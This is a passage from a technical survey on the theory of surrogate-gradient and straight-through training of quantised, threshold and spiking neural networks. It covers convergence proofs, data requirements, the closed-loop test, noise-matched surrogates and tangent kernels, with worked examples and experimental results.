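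At the spurious minimum, the identity surrogate gradient has length 2(m − 1)S*²/((m + 1)²√(2π)), which is zero only if m = 1 or S* = 0. Otherwise, |g|² is arbitrarily large near that point compared with the gain from an update, so the argument for descent fails.

Leaving a bad minimum is not a problem in itself. But the points where the surrogate gradient vanishes may not be minima of the loss, so training might leave good minima too. In this model, training does not leave good minima, because the identity surrogate gradient is zero when a = a* and ŵ = u.

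### Experiments on deeper networks

Yin and colleagues compared the three surrogates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The weights were real-valued and were initialized from trained conventional networks. The units had 2-bit or 4-bit outputs (4 or 16 levels), so these were not quite threshold networks.

| Network and dataset | Bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 2 | 98.49% | 99.24% | 99.23% |
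| LeNet-5, MNIST | 4 | 98.98% | 99.32% | 99.24% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 86.58% | 88.69% | 90.92% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 90.19% | 92.01% | 92.08% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |

The choice hardly matters on LeNet-5, which is shallow, but on the 20-layer network it decides whether training succeeds at all.

Yin and colleagues also tested the identity surrogate from good starting weights. They took 4-bit ResNet-20 weights trained with the ReLU and clipped-ReLU surrogates, which had training losses of 0.25 and 0.04 respectively, and continued training with the identity surrogate at a learning rate of only 0.00001. In both cases the training loss and validation error rose significantly within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). After another 200 epochs at normal learning rates, the network had settled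 at a much worse minimum. The loss function was the same throughout, so the surrogate alone drove the weights away from the good minima.

Yin and colleagues explain this by their theorem, but the theorem does not closely match these experiments. It covers a spurious minimum of a two-layer network, whereas these runs left good minima of a deep one. The ReLU surrogate, which the theorem supports, also drifted out of a good minimum on the 2-bit ResNet-20, though more slowly. The clipped ReLU has the same guarantee as the ReLU, yet it was 40 points more accurate on that network. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because the clipped ReLU levels off at both ends, as the quantised output does.

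### Classification without Gaussian inputs

Long, Yin and Xin (2020), in *Learning Quantized Neural Nets by Coarse Gradient Method for Non-linear Classification*, replaced the Gaussian assumption with the assumption that each class of inputs lies in its own subspace, orthogonal to those of the other classes, and surrounds the origin within that subspace. No hyperplane can separate such classes. The hidden units have separate weights, and their outputs can have two or more levels. The readout is fixed, and each hidden unit adds to the score of at most one class. The hinge loss is zero once the correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least 1.

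The theorem covers every surrogate that is 0 for negative z and lies between two positive constants for positive z. If the weights stay bounded during training, the relevant surrogate gradients shrink to zero. Every limit point of the weights then classifies the data perfectly, except in degenerate cases where some units coincide.

The proof tracks the length of the part of a unit's weight vector that lies in the subspace of its own class. Each update increases this length by at least a positive constant times the squared length of the surrogate gradient. If the total length is bounded, these increases have a finite sum, so the surrogate gradients must go to zero. A geometric argument then shows that, outside the degenerate cases, the loss is zero whenever the surrogate gradient is zero.

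The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the weights stay bounded, since lengths that can only grow might grow without limit. Its class of surrogates also excludes the clipped ReLU, which performed best in the earlier experiments, because its derivative is 0 for large z.

In a test with 24 hidden units of 4 bits each, the two classes lay in two planes in four-dimensional space. Training reached zero loss even when the planes met at an acute angle or the data were noisy, and took fewer updates the closer the angle was to 90°. The theorem therefore seems to assume right angles only to simplify the proof.

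### Binary weights that never settle

If the weights are binary too, training may have no resting point. *Recurrence of Optimum for Training Weight and Activation Quantized Networks* (Long, Yin and Xin, 2020) returns to Gaussian patches and fixes the readout at its correct value. The population loss is then |a|²θ/(2π), and the average ReLU surrogate gradient is |a|²(ŵ − u)/(2√(2π)). Training again updates stored real numbers, and the network uses their signs, multiplied by a common scale factor.

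The surrogate gradient is zero only if w points along u. If u is not proportional to a vector of +1s and −1s, binary weights cannot point along it, so the stored numbers keep moving. Long and colleagues prove that the binary weights then never converge. Whenever an entry of u is smaller than 1/√n in absolute value, the corresponding binary weight changes sign infinitely often.

They give an example with n = 4 and u = (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 0.957), for which the best binary weights are all positive. With a constant learning rate, each update lowers any of the first three stored numbers by some amount λ if it is positive, and raises it by 2λ if it is negative. The fourth stays positive. The first three can then go round in a cycle:

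| Update | First three stored numbers, in units of λ | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −, +, + |
| 1 | 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | +, −, + |
| 2 | 0.5, 1.5, −0.5 | +, +, − |
| 3 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −, +, + |

Each sign is correct two-thirds of the time, but the three are never all correct at once. The angle to u stays at 56°, whereas the best binary weights would give 43°. Yet each of these weights averages (½ + ½ − ½)/3 = 1/6 over a cycle, which is its value in u. Averaging the weights over many updates and then taking the signs would therefore give the best solution.

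This cannot happen if u is close enough to a binary vector. Long and colleagues prove that training then returns to the best binary weights infinitely often from any starting point, although it also keeps leaving them.

### Drift and perturbation with finite data

The three proofs so far use exact averages over the data distribution, which would take infinitely many inputs to compute. Jeong and colleagues gave the first analysis of how many inputs are enough. They use the earlier model with Gaussian patches and a fixed readout, except that the teacher's weights u are also binary, each +1/√n or −1/√n. They train on N inputs, with the ReLU surrogate for the units.

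With infinite data, the surrogate gradient at binary weights w would be |a|²(w − u)/(2√(2π)). Jeong and colleagues prove that with N inputs, each entry of the gradient differs from its infinite-data value by at most a constant times √(n/N). With high probability, this bound holds for all 2ⁿ binary w at once, so it applies at every w that training reaches.

Each stored number therefore changes by a drift plus a perturbation. If the number's sign is wrong, the drift has a fixed size D and moves it towards the correct sign. If the sign is right, the drift is zero. The perturbation is at most ρD in size, where ρ is proportional to n/√N.

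Suppose the correct sign is positive and ρ = 0.1. While the stored number is positive, it can fall by at most 0.1D per update, so when it first becomes negative it is no lower than −0.1D. The next update raises it by at least 0.9D, to 0.8D or more. It then stays positive for at least eight updates. The sign is wrong in at most one update out of nine, so the average over many updates has the correct sign.

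The general bound on the fraction of wrong updates is about ρ/(1 − ρ). The proof needs ρ to be below 1/5, and since ρ is proportional to n/√N, on the order of n² inputs are enough. Very few updates can be enough. With ρ = 0.1, a constant learning rate and stored numbers that start at zero, the signs of the average are all correct from the sixth update on.

For the weights themselves to equal u at some update, all n signs must be correct at the same time. Jeong and colleagues prove that of order n⁴ inputs are enough, and a simple count gives the same rate. If each sign is wrong in a fraction of about ρ of the updates, then at least one sign is wrong in a fraction of at most about nρ. All signs are therefore correct at some update when ρ is below 1/n, which takes N of order n⁴. Doubling n thus multiplies the required data by 4 for the averaged weights and by 16 for the weights themselves.

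In simulations with 128 patches and exact labels, the amount of data needed grew roughly as n² for both the final and the averaged weights, though the final weights needed more. These results suggest that the n² bound has the right form and that the n⁴ bound is too high. The bounds also depend on the readout. If all m readout weights have the same size and the labels are exact, the bound for the averaged weights is proportional to m²n². The simulations did not test the dependence on m, which was fixed at 128.

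### Leaving and returning under label noise

With exact labels, training stops once it reaches u, because every error is zero and so is the surrogate gradient. Jeong and colleagues also consider labels with random noise. The errors at u are then not zero, and the surrogate gradient is a fixed nonzero vector. The stored numbers move in one direction until one of them changes sign and the weights leave u. The drift then brings the weights back to u.

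Jeong and colleagues prove that, with on the order of n⁴ inputs, the weights visit u infinitely often. The weights also leave u infinitely often, with a probability of at least roughly ½ over the draw of the training data. The exception is a dataset whose noise happens to push every stored number further in its correct direction. They think the true probability of leaving is much higher. In their simulation with n = 25, noise of variance 1 and 140 inputs, the weights repeatedly visit and leave u.

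With noisy data, ordinary regression gets close to the true weights but almost never reaches them exactly. Training here does reach them exactly, but later updates change them again, so the final weights may be wrong even if many earlier ones were right. Taking the signs of the averaged weights is safer and requires less data.

### Inputs that are not centred

The Gaussian assumption matters in practice. Jeong and colleagues ran the same training on inputs of 32 patches with 9 numbers each, drawn either uniformly between 0 and 1 or as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The success rate over 100 runs was low and did not improve as the number of inputs rose from 5 to 195. Subtracting the mean from the inputs and dividing by the standard deviation raised the success rate markedly.

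After this step the second kind of input takes only the values −1 and +1, which is still far from Gaussian. A mean of zero and a standard scale seem to matter more than a bell-shaped distribution.

The effect was larger on MNIST. A network with two binarized convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to every patch, reached a training accuracy of about 30% without normalization. When Jeong and colleagues normalized both the images and the signals between layers, it reached about 96%. Kiemes's networks lost far less accuracy without batch normalization, but their units were ordinary ReLUs.

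### Training dynamics in high dimension

The results above show where training ends up, but little about how it gets there. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) describes the whole course of training for a simpler model, which has quantised weights and inputs, no hidden units, and an ordinary weighted sum as its output. The targets come from a linear teacher with Gaussian inputs. Training uses each example once and applies the identity surrogate to the weights.

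As the number of weights d grows, the randomness in the training curve averages out. Ichikawa and colleagues prove that two quantities, the overlap with the teacher's weights and the mean squared size of the stored weights, approach the solution of a pair of differential equations, with an error of order 1/√d. They assume that the part of the stored weights unrelated to the teacher stays Gaussian. Simulations with d = 900 closely followed the predicted curves.

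With quantised weights, the error on new data plateaus, then drops sharply and levels off. More bits give a lower final error. Limiting 3-bit weights to a range of ±0.25 slowed training and raised the final error, while moderate to large ranges made the drop come earlier. Quantising the inputs as well made training slower and less accurate, and with 3-bit inputs the error did not fall steadily.

The weights never settle, and their switching between levels adds to the final error. Let Δ be the gap between neighbouring weight levels, and suppose the ideal weight lies a fraction p of the way from one level to the next. For small learning rates, quantising the weights adds an error proportional to Δ²p(1 − p), which is the variance of a weight that spends a fraction p of its time at the upper level and the rest at the lower one. If p = 0.1, the added error is proportional to 0.09Δ². A weight that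 stayed at the nearer level would add only 0.01Δ², so in this case most of the added error comes from the switching rather than the coarse levels.

Quantisation can also make training more stable. When only the inputs are quantised, some quantisation ranges reduce the inputs' average squared size, which allows a higher learning rate than the unquantised model does.

### What the assumptions leave unproved

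*Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) still describes the theory of straight-through training as limited, although existing results clarify when such updates can act as useful, though biased, gradients. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, points out that most of these results assume Gaussian data, a teacher network or both. Ying also notes that convergence on the population loss does not show how well a network trained on a finite dataset will do on new data. Ying's own bounds avoid both assumptions, but they apply only to a network that behaves like a single perceptron.

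When a teacher network generates the labels, some weights give zero error, and every surrogate gradient vanishes at those weights. Such weights rarely exist for real datasets. When the network cannot fit its targets exactly, the surrogate gradient may be nonzero even at the best weights, as it is with noisy labels.

The models also avoid much of the difficulty of training hidden units. In three of the four analyses with threshold units, all the hidden units share one weight vector, so training has to find only one direction. In the classification model the units have separate weights, but the fixed readout assigns each unit to a class before training. None of the proofs covers networks whose hidden units must learn different parts of a task while the readout is also changing, as is usual in practice.

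Depth is a more basic obstacle. Yin and colleagues compare the surrogate gradient with the gradient of the population loss, but in later hidden layers that gradient is also zero almost everywhere. A unit in the second hidden layer receives only finitely many different binary vectors, however much data there is, so the population loss is flat in its weights except at isolated boundaries. Since a surrogate gradient cannot correlate positively with a zero gradient, a proof for deeper threshold networks would need a different comparison, such as the expected loss with noisy units or the change in loss over steps of finite size.

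## Whether a surrogate gradient is the gradient of another function

A surrogate gradient is not the gradient of the network's loss, but it might be the gradient of another function of the weights. Training would then be gradient descent on that function. With small enough steps, the function would fall at every update, so the weights could never return to a point they had left. Such a function always exists for a single threshold unit but usually does not for networks with hidden units, although noise, special starting weights and very large width each restore part of the guarantee.

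### A single unit

For the loss ½(H(z) − t)², one unit with pre-activation z = w·x has the surrogate gradient

(H(z) − t) · s(z) · x.

The two factors in front of x depend on the weights only through z. Integrating their product over z gives a function Φ(z) with slope (H(z) − t)s(z), and the gradient of Φ(w·x) with respect to w is exactly the surrogate gradient. For a whole dataset, we add up these functions over the training inputs.

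With the identity surrogate, Φ(z) is max(0, z) for target 0 and max(0, −z) for target 1. It is zero for a right answer, and for a wrong answer it is the distance from z to zero. The perceptron rule is gradient descent on this function. For Gaussian inputs and a teacher u, the function's average is |w|(1 − cos θ)/√(2π). The gradient of this average is (ŵ − u)/√(2π), which is the average surrogate gradient from the previous section. Unlike the error rate θ/π, the average goes to zero as w shrinks to zero, even if w points the wrong way.

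### The closed-loop test

Over a short step, a function changes by the inner product of its gradient with the step. These changes add up to zero along any path that ends where it began. A vector field with a nonzero total around some loop is therefore not the gradient of any function.

One extra weight is enough to make a surrogate gradient fail this test. Let a unit have the input x = 1, weight w and a trainable readout weight a, so that f = aH(w). The surrogate gradient of f has the components H(w) in a and a·s(w) in w. With the identity surrogate, a walk around a rectangle on which w stays positive gives:

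| Side of the rectangle | Component along the side | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| a rises from 0 to 1 at w = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| w rises from 0.5 to 1.5 at a = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a falls from 1 to 0 at w = 1.5 | 1 | −1 |
| w falls from 1.5 to 0.5 at a = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1. With the sigmoid surrogate, the second side contributes σ(1.5) − σ(0.5) instead, so the total is about 0.20. The true gradient passes the test because the true slope in w is zero on the second side.

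With two hidden units, the surrogate gradient can fail to be the gradient of any function even when the readout is fixed. Suppose both units have input 1 and readout weight 1, the target is 0, and the loss is ½f², where f is the network's output. With the identity surrogate, the components of the surrogate gradient for the weights w₁ and w₂ both equal f. Its line integral around the rectangle with w₁ between −1 and 1 and w₂ between −1 and 2 is again 1.

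Gygax and Zenke ran the test numerically on a small network with two hidden layers. They moved its weights around a circle in a randomly chosen plane and added up the surrogate slopes of the output. The totals settled at nonzero values as the steps became smaller, so rounding was not the cause. The true slopes of a version with sigmoid units added up to zero. Gygax and Zenke think another choice of surrogate would be unlikely to change the result.

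The test is strict because it requires a function whose gradient matches the surrogate gradient in both length and direction. A surrogate gradient can fail it and still point in the same direction as some function's gradient everywhere. In the rectangle example, let S be a function with slope s. The gradient of a·e^S(w) is e^S(w) times the surrogate gradient of f, so every small step along the surrogate gradient raises a·e^S(w). With two weights, a function whose gradient matches in direction exists near any point where the surrogate gradient is smooth and nonzero, but with three or more weights it usually doesn't.

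### Sign reversal

A surrogate can also give a slope the wrong sign. To show this, Gygax and Zenke needed a network with a true slope to compare, so they used sigmoids of steepness 100 in the forward pass and a surrogate of steepness 25 in the backward pass. The input x feeds a unit g, which feeds two units h₁ and h₂, which feed the output y:

g = σ(βwx),  h₁ = σ(βv₁g),  h₂ = σ(βv₂g),  y = σ(β(u₁h₁ + u₂h₂)).

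The values are x = 1, w = 0, v₁ = 0.05, v₂ = 0.1, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1. Then g = ½, and the pre-activations of h₁ and h₂ are 0.025 and 0.05. By the chain rule, the slope of y in w is a positive number times

u₁v₁ q(0.025) + u₂v₂ q(0.05) = 0.05 q(0.025) − 0.1 q(0.05),

where q(z) = σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)).

| Steepness β | q(0.025) | q(0.05) | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (true slope) | 0.0701 | 0.0066 | +0.0028 |
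| 25 (surrogate) | 0.2271 | 0.1731 | −0.0060 |

Raising w raises both h₁, which increases y, and h₂, which decreases it. At the true steepness, h₂ is 0.993 and can hardly rise further, so the effect of h₁ is larger. The flatter surrogate gives h₂ a substantial slope, and because v₂ is twice v₁, the effect of h₂ becomes larger and the surrogate gradient has the wrong sign. In this example, that happens for every surrogate steepness below about 42.

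If steps replace the sigmoids here, h₁ and h₂ always switch together and w has no effect on y, so neither sign is right. But a slightly different network shows the same error with real steps. Let g be 0 or 1, and let

h₁ = H(0.05g − 0.02),  h₂ = H(0.1g + 0.02),  f = h₁ − h₂.

When g switches from 0 to 1, h₁ switches on and h₂ stays on, so f rises from −1 to 0. With the identity surrogate, the slope of f with respect to g is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so an update meant to raise f pushes g towards 0.

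Gygax and Zenke conclude that training with surrogate gradients generally lowers the loss but need not end at a minimum of it.

### Surrogates derived from noise

Surrogates are easier to justify when the units are noisy. If a single unit outputs 1 with probability p(z), a surrogate derivative equal to p′(z) gives the exact gradient of the unit's average output.

For several layers, Gygax and Zenke use stochastic automatic differentiation, which Arya and colleagues published in 2022 for programs that make random discrete choices. Suppose a unit outputs 1 if a random number drawn between 0 and 1 is less than p. If p increases by a small amount ε and the random number stays the same, an output of 1 cannot change, and an output of 0 becomes 1 with probability ε/(1 − p). The method records the rate at which this probability grows, 1/(1 − p), together with the new output, then computes how the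 new output would affect the rest of the program. The resulting estimate is unbiased and varies much less than the difference between two independent runs. But backpropagation requires a single number for each slope, so it cannot use such a record.

Arya and colleagues therefore also defined a smoothed derivative, which multiplies the rate of the jump by its size. For an increase in p, this derivative is 1/(1 − p) if the output is 0, and 0 if it is 1. For a decrease, it is 0 if the output is 0, and 1/p if it is 1. Any weighted average of the two is also valid. Weighting the first by 1 − p and the second by p gives 1 for both outputs. By the chain rule, the smoothed derivative of the output with respect to z is then p′(z), which is the surrogate derivative matched to the noise. Gygax and Zenke show that the same calculation works layer by layer, given the random outputs of the previous layer,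 and that it also works for spiking units.

*Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks* (Shekhovtsov and Yanush, 2020) derives the same rule from the exact gradient of the expected loss, by substituting a slope for the effect of flipping each unit. The rule, which Hinton described in the 2012 lecture, is to draw random outputs in the forward pass and use the slope of the probability in the backward pass.

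Several common surrogates match some kind of noise. For sign units, uniform noise between −1 and 1 gives the clipped surrogate, and logistic noise of a suitable scale gives the tanh surrogate. The identity and ReLU surrogates for a unit's output do not match any kind of noise. A sign unit's average output rises from −1 to 1, so the area under a matching surrogate is 2, but the area under these two is infinite.

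Matching also makes the gradient independent of an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying a pre-activation by 10 doesn't change a sign unit's output, but with the identity as the surrogate, it makes the surrogate gradient 10 times as large. If the noise is also multiplied by 10, the matched surrogate becomes a tenth as high, which cancels the change. Gygax and Zenke point out that the theory doesn't determine which noise to use.

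The identity surrogate can be justified for binary weights. Suppose each weight is +1 with probability σ(r), where r is the stored number, and −1 otherwise. Shekhovtsov and Yanush show that updating r with the identity surrogate is then a form of mirror descent on these probabilities. Mirror descent is a variant of gradient descent that measures step size differently, here in a way that keeps every probability between 0 and 1. If the probability is instead (r + 1)/2, the matching method is gradient descent that moves r back into the interval from −1 to 1 whenever it leaves. Courbariaux and colleagues had introduced the same limit on r for practical reasons.

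### The bias that remains

Smoothing replaces a rare jump from 0 to 1 with a small, certain change. The two have the same average effect on the loss only if the loss is linear in the unit's output.

For squared error and one hidden layer, we can calculate the bias exactly. Let a unit have readout weight a and probability p of being on, and let f₀ be the network's output when it is off. Switching the unit on changes the loss ½(f − y)² by

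a(f₀ − y) + ½a².

The slope of the loss in the unit's output is a(f₀ − y) when the unit is off and a(f₀ − y) + a² when it is on, so on average it is a(f₀ − y) + pa². This is too large by (p − ½)a². For a single unit with a = 1, this bias can be as large as 0.5. For 100 units with a = 0.1, it is at most 0.005 per unit, while a(f₀ − y) is about 0.1 if the network's error is about 1. Shekhovtsov and Yanush argue more generally that the bias falls as a layer gets wider, at least at the start of training.

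This bias depends on how we write the loss. An output h that is always 0 or 1 satisfies h² = h, so we can replace the term ½a²h² with ½a²h without changing the loss at either value. The slope is then a(f₀ − y) + ½a² whether h is 0 or 1, which is exactly the difference in loss between the two outputs. Shekhovtsov and Yanush make the same correction for sign units. With this correction, the average surrogate gradient of a noisy network with one hidden layer is the true gradient of the expected loss. In principle every loss has such a form, but for most losses finding it takes too much computation. In deeper networks, each later layer also adds bias, because its probabilities are not linear in the outputs it receives.

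Shekhovtsov and Yanush measured the bias of surrogate gradients in networks that compress newsgroup messages into 8, 64 or 256 random bits. They compared each method's gradient with an average of 1,000 samples from an unbiased method. With few bits, the surrogate gradients repeatedly pointed in the wrong direction, and with more bits they became more accurate. After 1,000 passes through the data, switching to the unbiased method quickly lowered the training loss, especially with 8 and 64 bits.

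In a deep network for CIFAR-10, the bias did little harm. With matched surrogates for uniform, logistic and triangular noise, accuracy was 89.5% to 89.7% when the trained network ran without noise, and 90.0% to 90.6% when its outputs were averaged over ten noisy runs.

### What is lost without noise

Most threshold networks have no noise, so the derivation fails for them in two places. A noisy network takes a different random path through its possible activation patterns on each run, and the theory averages over these paths. A deterministic network always takes the same path for the same input and weights. Gygax and Zenke found that this often makes only a small difference.

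Removing the noise also removes the match between surrogate and noise. The matched surrogate would then be zero everywhere except at the threshold, so training has to use a flatter one, which matches a noisier network than the one in the forward pass.

Shekhovtsov and Yanush give a sufficient condition for the deterministic surrogate gradient to have a nonnegative inner product with the true gradient of the noisy network. Let L be a bound on how fast the slope of the loss with respect to any unit's output can change, and let P be the probability that the noisy network produces exactly the deterministic pattern. The condition is that every slope has magnitude at least 2L(1 − P) + L. But P is tiny in a wide layer. If each of 100 units has a 95% chance of giving its more likely output, P is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and every slope must be almost 3L. The condition is not necessary, so training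 may work even when it isn't met.

Gygax and Zenke trained spiking networks with and without noise on spoken digits in German and English. On speakers who were not in the training data, the noisy networks reached 85.1% accuracy and the deterministic ones 84.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The noisy networks did equally well with their noise switched off, but the deterministic ones did poorly with noise added. This shows that surrogate gradients can train noisy networks. It does not test whether matching the surrogate to the slope of the sigmoid that set the noise helps, because both kinds of network used the surrogate from SuperSpike, which does not match that slope.

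### A hidden layer that reduces to one perceptron

Ying describes a deterministic network with many hidden units for which the answer is exactly yes. The m hidden units have no biases and fixed readout weights aⱼ/√m, where each aⱼ is +1 or −1:

f = (1/√m) [a₁H(w₁·x) + … + aₘH(wₘ·x)].

The label y is +1 or −1, and the loss is the hinge loss max(0, ρ − yf), which is zero when yf is at least ρ. All hidden weights start at zero, and training processes one input at a time, using the identity surrogate.

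If yf is below ρ, the slope of the loss in f is −y, and the update is

wⱼ → wⱼ + ε y (aⱼ/√m) x.

The updates for different units differ only in the factor aⱼ/√m. Since all the weights start at zero, wⱼ always equals (aⱼ/√m)u, where u is one vector that all units share and that changes by

u → u + εyx.

The rows of the hidden weight matrix are therefore always multiples of u, so the matrix has rank one. Exactly the units with aⱼ = +1 are on when u·x is positive, and exactly those with aⱼ = −1 are on when it is negative. If half the units have each sign, f is √m/2 in the first case and −√m/2 in the second. f then has the same sign as u·x, so the network is a linear classifier. From this start it can't learn XOR, however many hidden units it has.

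The width condition is m ≥ 4ρ², which makes √m/2 at least ρ. The loss is then zero whenever the answer is right, so u changes only after a mistake or a tie, following the perceptron rule. Training is gradient descent on the single-unit function max(0, −y u·x). For ρ = 1, four hidden units are enough. With two, yf never exceeds 0.71, so every input causes an update and u is ε times the sum of all the vectors yx so far.

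Part of this holds for any starting weights. With fixed readout weights aⱼ and a loss ℓ(f), the identity surrogate changes wⱼ by −εℓ′(f)aⱼx, so each wⱼ equals its starting value plus aⱼc, where the vector c is the same for all units. As c·x increases, units with positive aⱼ can only switch on and units with negative aⱼ can only switch off, so f never falls. If ℓ is convex, ℓ′(f) never falls either, and integrating it over c·x gives a convex function of c. Training moves c by gradient descent on the sum of these functions over the training inputs. This does not contradict the loop test with two hidden units, because w₁ and w₂ always move by equal amounts there and so never go around the rectangle.

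The minimum of this convex function need not be a minimum of the network's loss. In the earlier example with target 0.8 and possible outputs 0 and 2, the function is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the unit's threshold, which is why the weight never settled. The shared vector also prevents the hidden units from learning different parts of a task independently. The argument fails if the readout is trainable, if there is a second hidden layer, or if the surrogate derivative depends on z.

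### Error on new data

Ying calls the reduction to a perceptron elementary and uses it to bound the network's error on new data. Suppose that some vector of length 1 classifies every possible input with margin at least γ, and that no input is longer than R. The perceptron's mistake bound then limits one pass through n independent examples to R²/γ² mistakes. Each example is new to the classifier that first meets it, so the chance of a mistake at that moment is that classifier's error rate. Averaged over the n classifiers that occur during the pass, the expected error rate is therefore at most

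R²/(γ²n).

For R = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 1%. It applies to a classifier picked at random from the pass, not necessarily to the final one. A majority vote of all n classifiers has at most twice this error. If the inputs have at least R²/γ² dimensions, no learning method can improve on the bound for all such data by more than a constant factor.

When no vector separates the data, Ying instead bounds the average of max(0, −y u·x) on new data. The proof compares two runs on datasets that differ in one example and shows that their weights stay close on average. After n² updates with a suitable learning rate, the averaged vector u does worse than any fixed vector v by at most about 4.2|v|R/√n for large n. We can infer little about classification errors from this bound, because the function is zero at u = 0 for all data, and Ying notes that the result does not by itself bound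 the error rate.

### The tangent kernel of a very wide network

Eilers, Memmesheimer and Goedeke (2024), in *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning*, study random starting weights and several trainable layers, but in the limit of infinite width. Their tool is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one input changes the output for another. If gradient descent takes a small step on the input x′, the output for x changes by −εℓ′(f(x′))K(x, x′), where

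K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

is the kernel and the gradients are with respect to the weights.

In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed that K approaches a fixed function as the layers of a suitably scaled network get wider, and that K stays the same during training if the activation function is smooth enough. Training with squared error then amounts to kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of the training targets.

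If we take the slopes of sign units as zero, the hidden weights contribute nothing to the kernel K, and only the readout learns. Eilers and colleagues instead approximate the sign function by the S-shaped curve erf(βz) and let β go to infinity. The kernel contains the average, over the units of a layer, of the slope for x times the slope for x′. Each slope has a height proportional to β but is large only when the pre-activation is within about 1/β of zero. For two different inputs, the probability that both pre-activations are that close to zero is proportional to 1/β², which cancels the two factors of β, so the average stays finite. For x = x′, there is only one pre-activation, so the probability is proportional to 1/β and the average grows like β.

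If the pre-activations have variance 1, this average is about 12.7 for identical inputs at β = 20. For two inputs whose pre-activations have correlation ½, it approaches 0.74 as β grows. In the limit, kernel regression predicts the right target at every training input and 0 everywhere else, which makes it useless for regression on new inputs. The sign of the prediction at large but finite β can still be used to classify them. Under some conditions, this sign is the sign of a sum of the training labels, each weighted by the kernel.

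With a surrogate, a training step on x′ moves the weights along the surrogate gradient, but the effect on the output for x still depends on the true gradient. The kernel therefore becomes the inner product of the true gradient for x and the surrogate gradient for x′. It contains only one steep slope, so its limit is finite even for x = x′. Unlike an ordinary tangent kernel, it is generally not symmetric, so training on x′ can affect the output for x more than training on x affects the output for x′.

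Training can lower the loss even though the kernel is not symmetric. Let e be the vector of errors on the training inputs and M the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of those inputs. With very small steps, e changes at the rate −Me, so the loss ½|e|² changes at the rate −e·Me. This rate is negative for every nonzero e if the symmetric part of M, the average of M and its transpose, has only positive eigenvalues. Eilers and colleagues assume this condition in their theorem about training.

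One experiment compared the limiting kernel's prediction with 500 trained networks on a regression task with 15 training points on a circle. Each network had two hidden layers of 500 sign units and was trained for 30,000 steps with a surrogate based on the error function. The average of the trained networks was close to the kernel's prediction, and most individual networks lay within two standard deviations of it, as the theory predicts. The averages already agreed well at a width of 100. They differed from the prediction for networks in which only the readout learns, so training the hidden layers had an effect. The experiment did not test the asymmetric case, because inputs on a circle all have the same length and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, which makes it symmetric.

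The agreement has not been proved for the sign function. Eilers and colleagues prove that the kernel stays fixed during training only for activation functions with bounded derivatives that do not change too abruptly. They obtain the kernel for sign units by letting the width go to infinity first, and then the steepness. A real network of sign units has finite width and infinite steepness from the start, and nobody has shown that the limits can be taken in the other order. At finite width, sign units have no usable kernel, because the kernel contains the true gradient, which misses the jumps.
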